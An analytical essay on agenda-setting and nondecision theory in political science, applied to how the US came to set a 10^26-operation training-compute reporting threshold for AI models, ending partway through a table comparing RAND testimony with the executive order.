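# Agenda-setting, nondecisions and invisible influence in AI safety policy

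## What governments asked about advanced AI, and who tried to shape the questions

Agenda-setting is influence over the agenda, the set of questions officials seriously consider at a given time. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s that control over the agenda is a form of power, and that it is hard to study because it usually leaves no vote to count. In one American case, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on any AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

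Congress did not vote on the order. Its text gives no reason for the threshold (Federal Register, 2023), and no public vote or meeting shows why officials chose to ask about the amount of computation. They could have asked what a model can do, how many people use it, or whose job applications it rejects. People outside government had proposed thresholds of this kind before the order. AI safety advocates, meaning people and groups outside government who press for action on severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, often get credit for the choice, and their opponents blame them for it. Whether they deserve either depends on what officials would have asked without them.

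### Training compute

To train an AI model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes. The law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled. People easily confuse this total with the speed of the chips. A 2024 Associated Press story published by KSL, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, wrongly gave the American threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". The order did contain a per-second figure, but it was for computing clusters, whose owners had to report those above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations.

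*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, by Clark, estimates what 10^26 operations would cost at early 2024 prices. An Nvidia H100, then the company's latest AI chip, performs about 8 × 10^14 useful operations per second if the developer gets 40% of its rated speed. That is 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 35 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, they cost $69 million, and Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, for a total of roughly $104 million. A run of 10^25 operations would have cost about $10 million. Many companies had spent that much on one model, but very few had spent $104 million.

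Regulators liked training compute as a measure for practical reasons. Models trained with more compute had fairly reliably made fewer errors and had wider abilities. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test, and the expense of large training runs keeps universities and small firms out of scope. The threshold of 10^26 operations was roughly five times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and higher than the figure for any model then known.

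But training compute is only an indirect measure of a model's danger, which depends on what the model can do. A small model trained on biological data could be hazardous with a fraction of the compute, which is presumably why the order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for such models. Better algorithms also change how much a model can do with a given amount of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports an estimate that every nine months they improve language models as much as doubling the compute budget would. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that initial training accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute when European legislators drafted their own threshold, but developers now get much of their improvement from other methods that the rules often don't count.

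In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, McCandlish warned that a rule based only on that threshold could miss some highly capable models. A government that asks only about models above 10^26 operations would now not learn about many of the models it presumably had in mind.

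### What the threshold triggered, and what became of it

In law, a compute threshold picks out a few models for attention and triggers some duty, without any finding that the models are dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that a threshold should only bring a model to the regulator's notice, and that tests and risk assessments should inform the choice of precautions. The European Union's AI Act goes further by presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, test the model, secure it and report serious incidents.

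Executive Order 14110 required frontier model reporting, meaning that developers of the most capable models had to tell the government about their training, security and test results. A company had to disclose its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers. It had to say who owned and held the model's weights, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. It also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the government's standards agency wrote guidance on such tests, the company had to report anything it had found about whether the model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws, be used to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

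These provisions did not require a company to seek permission or to stop. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the reporting duty under a Korean War-era statute on defence production, and required it to replace the interim thresholds with its own and keep them up to date. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to establish regular reporting. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office.

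The federal government returned to the subject with Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which asks developers to let agencies examine new models for up to 30 days before wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that, unlike a licensing or clearance scheme, the procedure is voluntary and stops short of formal approval. The government is still asking about frontier models, but the order selects them differently, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations.

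### The people and organisations involved

AI safety advocates come largely from two overlapping networks. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen traces one to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the online forum LessWrong, and the other to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The money came from effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $530 million into AI risk since 2016. Justen discloses working at a journalism centre that the foundation funds. The Future of Life Institute was among the organisations that reached the general public. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

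The AI industry is divided over regulation. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that in the 2026 midterm elections, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to a campaign network that wants a single light federal law to override state rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit on the other side, which wants binding rules for frontier developers. Anthropic is therefore both a company the rules would bind and a large funder of the campaign for them, which makes it harder to separate what "advocates" and "industry" each achieved.

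Another group of critics thinks the attention to catastrophe is the problem. Researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had documented biased facial recognition and other discriminatory systems for years before the order, and they want regulators to address the harms AI does now. Schneier's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay that sides with many of their concerns, describes them as trying to pull officials' attention back from the distant future. According to Justen, the White House had already drawn on their work in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a year before the executive order.

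Opponents of regulation include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI until he left the White House earlier this year (Axios, *Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). They suspect that safety rules protect large incumbents from start-ups. Horowitz objected to the threshold on the grounds that a model of that size might be the one that cures cancer. These camps also use the same words for different things. An earlier edition of Gage's guide points out that "safety" can mean preventing extinction, discrimination or harm to children, and that opponents of regulation consider it a polite name for regulatory capture, the bending of rules to suit the firms they govern.

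Finally, the officials had aims of their own, and many had thought about AI for years before anyone lobbied them on it, though accounts of influence tend to treat them as passive.

Some had done that thinking at institutions that the advocates' funders paid for. Jason Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely at the time, and joined the White House in March 2021. He now heads RAND, a research organisation that helped draft the 2023 order. The Washington Examiner obtained documents that show Matheny bringing in Ben Buchanan from the same centre to work on AI policy (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI, replied that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He later advised Anthropic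 (The Daily Beast, *Biden staffers find powerful new home to keep up fight against Trump*). Tarun Chhabra also worked at the Georgetown centre, the National Security Council and Anthropic, according to his official biography (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Tarun Chhabra Bio*, 2026).

Careers like these show how ideas could have reached government. They don't show which ideas did, or who influenced whom, since a foundation may simply fund people who already agree with it. It is also unclear how typical these careers are. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists 98 former senior Biden staff who went to the AI industry, but its researchers were looking for such people and give no figure for those who went elsewhere. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI policy team*, which is hostile to Biden's approach, found that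 most of the top AI staff had gone to universities and think tanks.

### Question, answer and exclusion

People use "influence" for at least three achievements, one of which is getting a question asked. Before October 2023, no US rule required developers to report how much compute they used to train a model. Whoever got officials to ask for this changed the agenda, regardless of the reporting threshold the officials chose.

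Another is getting the answer one prefers to a question that is already there. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. That is an argument about the answer, and it takes for granted that compute is worth asking about. (McCandlish also wants rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, which would put new questions on the agenda.)

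The last way to shape the questions is to keep one from being asked. European law requires developers above its threshold to provide information about their models' energy consumption, but the American reporting list had no such item. The list alone does not show whether somebody kept it off or nobody proposed it.

People can get a question onto the agenda without getting the answer they want. In 2025 Sacks and his allies wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating AI, and in July the Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Judging their influence by that vote would put it near zero and miss most of what they had accomplished, which was to make the Senate decide whether states should be allowed to regulate AI while state legislators were busy doing so. The proposal returned in November as an addition to the annual defence bill and failed again. In December Trump signed an executive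 order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

Lobbying records have a similar bias, partly because the law exempts most of the ordinary ways of introducing a new idea. Suppose a researcher publishes an article proposing that developers report their largest training runs, testifies about it before a committee of Congress, and replies in writing to a White House official's request for details. None of this is a "lobbying contact". The statute's text in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* excludes speeches, articles and other published material, and the version at Justia (2002) exempts testimony and written replies to officials. If a company's lobbyist calls the same official to ask for a higher threshold, that does count, because the Justia text covers contacts about the "formulation, modification, or adoption" of an executive order. An advocate's unprompted call to suggest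 the idea would count too, so the records can include some early-stage advocacy.

Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the number of lobbyists working on AI was flat from 2020 through 2022, rose sharply in 2023, and passed 3,500 in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reported that Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google in the lead. Much of this lobbying probably followed attention that AI was already getting. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists its subjects as export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, all of which Washington was already debating. The company's lobbyists met members of both chambers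 and White House officials. A list of such meetings shows who had access, but not who raised which subject. A disclosure also might not reveal an effort to keep a proposal off the agenda, because the lobbyist could truthfully report having worked on "artificial intelligence".

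## The three faces of power and whether a nondecision can be observed

Political scientists faced this problem in the 1950s, when they were arguing about who ran American towns. The sociologist Floyd Hunter had studied a city of half a million people and concluded that a small group of leaders set its policies and limited public discussion to subjects they approved of. C. Wright Mills had made a similar case about the whole country. The political scientist Robert Dahl found it astounding that neither had tested the idea against a series of actual decisions. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, reprints a 1974 essay that grew out of this debate and reconsiders parts of it.

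### Dahl's test

Dahl says that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. To show that a ruling elite exists, a researcher has to specify exactly who belongs to it, collect a fair sample of important decisions on which its members wanted something that other groups opposed, and find that the members regularly got what they wanted. Prevailing in open decisions is the first face of power.

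Dahl applied the idea in New Haven, Connecticut, to decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he recorded who had proposed the option that won, who had blocked someone else's proposal and who had made a proposal that lost, then added up the successes and defeats. Different people were most successful in different fields. Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city, and that elected politicians could not ignore an issue for long if voters cared about it.

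In a hypothetical town, Alder Falls, a quarry is the largest employer and its trucks drive past the primary school. Parents ask the council to ban the trucks during school hours. The quarry's manager speaks against the ban, and the council rejects it by five votes to two. A researcher using Dahl's method can read the minutes, interview the councillors, and record a win for the quarry and a loss for the parents. A second researcher would probably get the same result, which is the method's great attraction. The method isn't biased towards reassuring conclusions either, since, as Lukes concedes, it would reveal an elite in a town where one group kept winning.

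Dahl's rough test of influence also counts a person who "initiates a policy where no opposition appears". Lukes points out that this is hard to reconcile with a method that otherwise requires open conflict. But this part of Dahl's work fits AI policy best, since the American compute threshold never came to a vote.

### Issues that never reach a vote

In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider argued that every political organisation makes some conflicts easy to pursue and suppresses others. He wrote that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out", and called this the mobilization of bias. The bias lies in ordinary rules, habits and values that determine, for example, who may propose an agenda item or which complaints sound reasonable. It need not favour a small elite. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who did the most to develop the idea, thought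 that opponents of the Vietnam War had faced a bias that favoured a clear majority.

Bachrach and Baratz argued against Dahl in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), a short article that Stone (2006) ranks first in its journal's "top twenty", with 543 citations. They accepted that A has power when A wins an open decision, but argued that A also has power when A builds up values and procedures that confine public debate to questions harmless to A. This second face of power is control over which questions come up for decision. They admitted that the most successful manoeuvres of this kind produce no decision on any specific issue.

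Suppose Alder Falls requires any item about roads to go through the roads committee. The committee's chair, who sells diesel to the quarry, receives the parents' request in March and never puts it on an agenda. The council therefore never votes on it, and a tally of the year's decisions contains nothing about trucks.

The chair has made a nondecision, an act or practice that stops a demand from reaching the point of decision. If the council had heard the parents and voted to do nothing, that would have been a decision. If nobody had asked for a ban or thought about one, the council's inaction alone would have been neither a decision nor a nondecision.

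Bachrach and Baratz changed their definition of a nondecision. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) described nondecision-making as the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They also thought that the mobilization of bias could suppress an issue simply by existing. *Power and Poverty* (1970) defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. It might suppress a demand before anyone voiced it, keep it from reaching the council, or defeat it later when officials came to carry it out. The new definition made nondecisions easier to look for, since a decision usually has an author and a date. It also covered much more, as their critics noticed.

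The 1963 article defines "power" more narrowly than most people do. A has power over B only if they disagree and B gives way for fear of losing something B values more. If A changes B's course without any such threat, A has influence. If B complies because the request makes sense by B's own values, A has authority. AI safety advocates had little to threaten a White House official with, so most of what people call their power would be influence, or authority in the case of officials who already shared their outlook. Lukes uses "power" more broadly, to mean the ability to bring about significant effects, especially on people's interests.

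### Power without acting

The quarry can keep its trucks running without the committee chair's help. A mother in Alder Falls drafts a petition but leaves it in a drawer, because half her street works at the quarry and she expects trouble. The quarry has done nothing, and its manager may not know she exists. Holding back a demand because one expects it to be refused or punished is called anticipated reaction.

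Bachrach and Baratz found a real example in a study of a small rural town, given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances, but they prudently kept quiet because rural values prevailed in the town, it decided everything by unanimous vote, and few of its leaders were professionals. The administrators decided this themselves, without anyone else having made a decision about them.

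A more contentious example comes from New Haven, where Mayor Richard Lee had set up a Citizens Action Commission of prominent residents to back his redevelopment plans. The commission never vetoed any of his proposals, which Dahl took as a sign that it was virtually powerless. *Two Faces of Power* replied that the lack of vetoes could just as plausibly mean that the commission, or the interests it represented, had so much power that Lee proposed nothing it would object to.

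In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, Wolfinger (1971) thought that other evidence could decide between them. He had watched Lee at work, and noted that by the early 1960s people in New Haven saw the commission as under the mayor's control. On one measure of urban renewal, based on federal grants, the city had about $790 per resident in 1966, against an average of about $54 for all cities. This suggests that Lee was not a timid mayor, but it doesn't settle what he left out. Dahl had found that the city's business leaders cared mainly about preventing tax increases, so they could have welcomed any amount of federally funded building while still deterring a mayor from raising taxes.

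Anticipated reaction does not always protect the strong, either. Wolfinger pointed out that Springdale's village board used to give way to an active citizens' club because board members feared the club would run rival candidates. In Seattle, another researcher had identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of its leading members favoured a law against compulsory union membership but were afraid to say so publicly, and the proposal lost.

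People can also be wrong about the reaction they fear, which Bachrach and Baratz called "misanticipated reactions". Even if the quarry's manager would happily have rerouted the trucks, the petition goes unsubmitted, and a researcher who asked only about the manager's intentions wouldn't learn why the subject never came up.

Lukes came to think that his 1974 essay was wrong to define power by its exercise. Power is a capacity that its owner may never need to use, so inactivity isn't evidence of weakness. Lukes also warns against equating power with the resources that might produce it, such as money, status or weapons. One foundation has spent more than $530 million on AI risk, but that spending alone doesn't show what the foundation could make officials do.

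The political theorist Keith Dowding suggested that the older debate had mistaken luck for power. *Power and Luck* (2012), which criticizes Dowding's approach, quotes the charge as "Luck is not power". If a state law happened to forbid towns to restrict trucks, the quarry would get what it wanted without having any power over the council. An advocate whose proposal matches what officials were going to do anyway is lucky in the same way. Success looks the same from outside in either case, so an observer needs some knowledge of what would otherwise have happened to distinguish luck from power.

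### Shaping what people want

Bachrach and Baratz's approach required somebody to have a grievance, though it could be a covert one that no official had ever heard. If an observer could find no conflict at all, they said, the presumption must be that people agreed. They thought perhaps only a philosopher could usefully analyse whether such agreement was genuine or the product of power.

In a 1974 essay, Lukes argued that power may work best when it stops people from having grievances at all. This third face of power shapes people's "perceptions, cognitions and preferences" so that they accept their place in the existing order, whether because they see no alternative to it, think it natural, or even value it. As a result, no demand or conflict arises.

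In a third version of Alder Falls, nobody complains about the trucks. Dust from the road makes the children cough, but their parents believe children always cough in a dry summer. The newspaper prints the quarry's press releases, and the quarry pays for the school's nature club. There is no vote to record and no suppressed request. An interviewer going door to door would hear that everything was fine.

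The essay gave all three faces one definition, that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests. In 2005 Lukes called this a mistake, because the powerful can also advance other people's interests. The essay was about domination, which is only one kind of power. It also treated each side as having a single set of interests, when people have several that conflict. A parent in Alder Falls may want both clean air for a child and a job at the quarry.

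In a preface published by Circus Bazaar in 2025, after the book's third edition in 2021, Lukes stresses that the faces reinforce one another. For instance, censorship can lead people to censor themselves, and they may come to believe in the limits they first accepted out of fear.

For Lukes, to say that a company exercised power is to hold it responsible, so he does not attribute every harmful belief to an exercise of power. The company must have been able to act differently and to find out what it was doing. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if it never checked the effects, because it could have checked. Cigarette companies did not exercise power over smokers in this sense before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. In the quarry example, a researcher would have to establish when the managers could have known about the dust.

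### Can anyone count what did not happen?

Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, stated the basic difficulty, which is that for every event there are infinitely many things that did not happen. In the year Alder Falls did not ban trucks, it also did not build a tramway or secede from its county. Polsby was willing to study outcomes that a significant number of residents had wanted but not got, and he thought the New Haven method had a reasonable chance of detecting those that people had pursued. But he would not accept an outsider choosing which non-events residents ought to have cared about.

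Wolfinger went further, arguing that research on nondecisions rested on unrealistic assumptions about politics and needed data that were hard or impossible to get. He thought that even the available data would not show who had power. He also argued that researchers were already studying the worthwhile parts of the idea, such as the effects of different forms of city government, without the concept of nondecisions.

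His best evidence came from *Power and Poverty*. He observed that its definition seemed to turn every victory by a decision-maker into a nondecision. In Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz had counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. They even counted the main business association's "warm support for the cause of racial integration", on the grounds that it helped to keep middle-class and militant black residents divided. If opposing a group and supporting it both count as suppressing its demands, it is hard to think of anything the association could have done that wouldn't count. Bachrach and Baratz also surveyed Baltimore residents, which is a way to discover grievances that never reached city hall, but made almost no use of the results. Lukes, who was on their side of the argument, also found the study thin.

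Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept confuses covert control, where somebody deliberately suppresses an issue as the committee chair did in Alder Falls, with a general mobilization of bias, which nobody may be directing and which can work against the people in charge. Debnam also argued that the concept adds nothing to the study of decisions. Once a researcher knows that the chair received the request and chose not to act on it, that choice is a decision like any other, and Dahl could have included it in the tally.

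Bachrach and Baratz had partly answered this in 1963. They granted that a nondecision is not itself visible, but argued that a researcher can identify a latent issue and the rules and values that press on it, and so can study how they affect it. The Springdale administrators, for example, had complaints they could describe and reasons for keeping them quiet. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), Bachrach and Baratz accused Debnam of contradicting himself by saying both that the ordinary study of decisions could observe such acts and that they were non-events nobody could observe.

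This exposes a flaw in Debnam's argument but does not fully answer the complaint that the concept is superfluous. A more practical defence is that Dahl could have counted the chair's choice only if he had known to look for it, and a researcher who begins with a list of council votes has no reason to look. The distinction between covert control and general bias is worth keeping in any case. An official might drop a question because a lobbyist telephoned, or never think of it because everyone in the office had the same training, but only the first case involves an identifiable person who prevented the question from being asked.

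In the same reply, Bachrach and Baratz conceded that their idea of an interest might be too narrow because it relied on what people themselves felt, and they pointed to Lukes for an alternative. The most serious objection to Lukes's third face is that an analyst who says contented parents in Alder Falls are under the quarry's power has to claim to know their real interests better than they do. Polsby had already seen that an analyst who assigns interests to a class can accuse it of "false class consciousness" whenever it disagrees with him, so that no evidence could prove him wrong.

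Lukes answered that people's real interests are what they would choose for themselves if they could choose fairly independently of the power in question. That is a prediction, and the best time to look for evidence of it is when the power weakens or a way out appears. Lukes cites the reaction of the Czechs when their government relaxed its controls in 1968. In India, large numbers of Untouchables converted at various times to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which promised equality, even though the caste system might seem to rest on real agreement about values. Lukes admits that such evidence is indirect and never conclusive, but it does show what people did. Someone without evidence of that kind should probably claim only the second face of power. Critics who believe that AI safety advocates have frightened the public out of caring about discrimination need the same kind of evidence, and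 so do advocates who believe that the industry has lulled the public.

### Two steel towns and a coal valley

Wolfinger complained in 1971 that nobody had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. The same year, Matthew Crenson published *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, which asked why some American cities had taken so long to treat dirty air as a political issue. According to Lukes, Crenson began by showing that neither the amount of pollution nor the make-up of the population could fully explain the differences between cities.

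Crenson then compared two neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally bad air. East Chicago passed a pollution ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its ordinance, no strong party organisation. Gary had a strong party organisation and depended for its prosperity on one dominant company, US Steel, which had built the city.

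US Steel seldom intervened. Crenson argued that its reputation for power was enough, because people in Gary anticipated its reaction and for a long time did not raise the issue of air pollution. When campaigners did raise it, the company would not take a clear position. One campaigner, who wished there had been a fight, recalled that executives would agree air pollution was terrible and then do nothing for or against the ordinance. The issue finally came up largely because the state or federal government was threatening to act. Crenson argued that even then, US Steel shaped the content of the ordinance without acting on it.

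If a nondecision requires an act or practice rather than just inaction, it is a stretch to call this a nondecision by US Steel. People in Gary held back, and the company contributed mostly by its presence rather than by anything it did. Lukes still calls this an exercise of power, arguing that inaction can have definite consequences when action was possible. But the evasive answers campaigners received come closer to a practice that somebody could have observed at the time.

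Because two cities are a small sample, and these two differed in both their industry and their parties, Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to flourish as an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and its chances fell where industry kept silent. A strong party generally reduced its chances too, since clean air is not the kind of specific favour that party machines deal in, but where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party improved them. Issues also affected one another, and cities preoccupied with attracting business tended to ignore air pollution.

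Debnam admired the ingenuity of this comparison but thought it reduced the cities to "little more than statistical artifacts". The comparison shows that reputation and silence went together, but the story of Gary is needed to suggest why. I think the weakest point in the study concerns what residents wanted.

Lukes thinks it safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, provided that they would not lose their jobs in exchange for cleaner air. In a city that depended on one steel company, many people may have doubted that they could have cleaner air and keep their jobs.

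John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) examines why the people of the Clear Fork Valley, in the Appalachian mountains on the border of Tennessee and Kentucky, protested so little. A British-owned company had acquired most of the valley's land in the late nineteenth century, and coal made money for outsiders while residents stayed poor. Gaventa traced the valley's history from the land purchases through the coal camps and the politics of the miners' union, and he worked with residents who were beginning to organise in the 1970s.

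Gaventa concluded that the three faces had built on one another. People who had lost open fights learned not to start new ones. Many feared losing their jobs or the homes they rented from the company, and over time some came to see their situation as simply the way things were. His main evidence that they had not freely consented was that when the pressure eased or a new opening appeared, residents did raise demands, including demands about strip mining and the low taxes on the company's land. Gaventa was helping some of them, so a sceptic could say that outsiders had introduced the grievances. The history includes earlier conflicts in which he had no part, which partly answers that objection.

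### Three rules of evidence

Lukes draws two requirements from Crenson's study. The researcher needs a reason to think that people would otherwise have acted differently, and has to identify the means by which somebody prevented it. Taken together, the work of Crenson, Gaventa, and Bachrach and Baratz supports a slightly more demanding set of rules for anyone who claims to have found a nondecision:

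1. There is a comparable case in which the issue did arise. It may be another place, like East Chicago, or the same place at another time, like the Clear Fork Valley when the pressure eased.
2. Some people had the grievance at the time, and there is evidence of it other than the analyst's opinion of what they should have wanted.
3. An identifiable mechanism stopped the grievance from reaching the point of decision, such as a committee rule, a threat, or a well-founded fear of one.

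Comparing similar towns addresses Polsby's problem of infinite non-events, because an issue that came up in one town was a real possibility in the other. Evidence of a grievance keeps the researcher from inventing other people's interests, and evidence of a mechanism distinguishes a nondecision from neglect. A claim that meets only one of these rules is weak. For example, American frontier model reporting left out energy consumption, which European law covers, but this difference supplies only the comparison.

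Springdale has a grievance and a mechanism, but Bachrach and Baratz offered no similar town where the school administrators had spoken up. Gary does well on the comparison and fairly well on the mechanism. Its campaigners certainly had a grievance once they began to campaign, but for the years of silence before that, Crenson has to rely more on assumptions about what anyone would want. In Alder Falls, the request that the committee chair buried would meet all three rules if a neighbouring quarry town had debated a truck ban. The contented parents would fail the second, and a researcher would have to wait for a change, such as a doctor's report on the coughing, and see how they responded.

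Even a claim that meets all three rules can leave the credit or blame unclear. Suppose that the chair's delay and the neighbours' fear of the quarry would each have been enough to keep trucks off the agenda. Removing either one would have changed nothing, yet it would be odd to say that neither had anything to do with the outcome. Lukes calls the exercise of power in such a case "operative", in contrast with the "effective" kind, where one actor's conduct made the difference.

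### From non-events to counts of events

Baumgartner (2016), in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, recalls that the difficulty of studying "power" and "influence" had split political science more than fifty years earlier. The difficulty mattered because, as Schattschneider and Bachrach and Baratz had shown, a country could appear to have open debate but still be elitist if the powerful could restrict that debate to questions that did not threaten them. The split left researchers with an unattractive choice between studying decisions, which they could count, and exclusions, which they could mostly only argue about.

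Many later researchers who studied agendas concentrated on the issues that reached them. John Kingdon interviewed people in Washington about where their ideas came from. Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built the Policy Agendas Project, which sorts congressional hearings, laws, news stories and other records since the 1940s into a fixed set of topics. Researchers in other countries adopted the approach.

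This made the subject much more like ordinary science. A researcher can see what year Congress began holding hearings on a topic, how fast attention grew and whether newspapers covered it first. Anyone who doubts the answer can recode the hearings, but nobody could check the Baltimore study that way. The long series also guard against the common mistake of starting an account of influence with the arrival of one's favourite advocates and missing hearings held ten years earlier.

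The counts are much less useful for detecting nondecisions, the problem that started the argument. If a coder finds forty items on roads in the Alder Falls council minutes and none on trucks outside the school, the absence could mean that nobody minded the trucks, that the chair kept the request off the agenda, or that a petition is lying in a drawer. A broad topic code can hide an exclusion entirely, since a hearing filed under computers may have dealt with training compute or with biased hiring software. The counts also don't show who caused a rise in attention.

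Comparing counts across places recovers some of the lost information. If a topic had no hearings in one country and forty in another, that difference at least satisfies the first rule of evidence. To establish the grievance and the mechanism, a researcher still has to find the draft that somebody cut or the person who decided not to send it.

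## Document trails behind the compute threshold

A document trail is a dated series of texts in which a reader can follow the same proposal, number or wording into policy. Advocates of a compute threshold published much of what they wrote, so a researcher can look for copied numbers and phrases. The trail behind the American threshold runs from March 2023 to the executive order of October 30, 2023, and then into European, Californian and New York law. It has one large gap because the White House did not publish its drafts. The trail shows what outsiders proposed and what the president signed, but not who turned the proposals into the order.

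### From "X FLOPs" to 10^26

In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit published *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a technical scheme for checking whether developers obey rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) The scheme was meant to let an inspector, called the Verifier, find out how much compute a developer had used, along with some facts about the training data and methods. A government could then ban certain runs, require approval for them, or just make developers report them. Seven months later the United States adopted more or less the last option. But Shavit's sample rule covers training for more than "X FLOPs" (floating-point operations, the arithmetic that most AI training consists of) and leaves the number blank.

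*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) made eight recommendations to a Senate committee on March 8. One was to consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what its owners use it for. With that tracking, the government would have known who had the chips, but the recommendation didn't specify how large a training run had to be to come to officials' notice.

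In April Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was giving his own opinions, posted twelve ideas for American policy. Several concern "frontier AI models", which the post defines by their capabilities or, more simply, by a compute budget, for example "as much compute as $1 billion can buy today". Muehlhauser wanted the government to license large computing clusters and frontier models. Developers would have to protect their models from theft and let an independent auditor test them. Other ideas included reporting AI incidents, clearer liability for harm, and switches that could quickly shut down a large cluster.

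Muehlhauser wrote in the post that none of the ideas were original and that experts had begun to draft details for most of them, which the post left out. Many people had also been asking for such a list. Private drafts and an audience for them therefore existed by April, so anyone who credits the post for the order may be crediting only the public part of a larger body of work.

The White House science office also invited public comment on national priorities for AI, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, responded. *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, recommended that the government require developers to report training runs "above a certain threshold". It also recommended that companies selling very large amounts of compute identify their customers. The published summary gives no figure for the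 reporting threshold or for what counts as a very large amount of compute.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, dated July 6, 2023, is the earliest text in the public trail to name 10^26. Markus Anderljung of GovAI is its first author, and his co-authors include Shavit and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The figure may have appeared earlier in a memo that never became public.

The paper gives the number tentatively, in three places. A footnote suggests that regulators could start with models that use more compute than perhaps any model so far, and adds that 10^26 operations would qualify on published estimates. An appendix offers 10^26 as an example of a simple cut-off, just after the authors say they "do not have a definite recommendation". The paper later proposes exempting models below "(say)" 10^26, so that small companies and academics would know the rules did not apply to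 them. The authors estimate that a training run of that size would cost around $100 million or more in compute alone. At that price, Muehlhauser's $1 billion would have bought roughly 10^27 operations, so people in the same network had not settled on one threshold by the spring.

A researcher could fairly easily arrive at 10^26 without copying anyone. Someone who wanted a round number just above the training compute of every existing model, and who counted in powers of ten as the field does, would have picked it.

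Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had previously worked on technology and national security at the White House, presented the number to Congress on September 19, 75 days after the paper. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023), he told a Senate subcommittee that the threshold for one of six proposed measures "could be" 10^26 operations, several times more than any existing system had used. President Biden signed the order, with 10^26 as its interim threshold, 41 days later.

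### Six recommendations beside Section 4

Senator Ted Cruz thought RAND had an outsized role in the order and cited the testimony as evidence. In a letter to Matheny on September 13, 2024, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" that Alstott had made. A footnote refers to both the order and the testimony, but the letter does not compare them item by item. The table makes that comparison for Section 4, which covers safety and security.

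| What Alstott recommended | What Section 4 contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of large computing clusters must report them, secure them, and identify customers whose computations may be training runs for powerful AI | Owners must report clusters. Commerce must propose rules for identifying foreign customers. No duty to secure clusters | Weakened |
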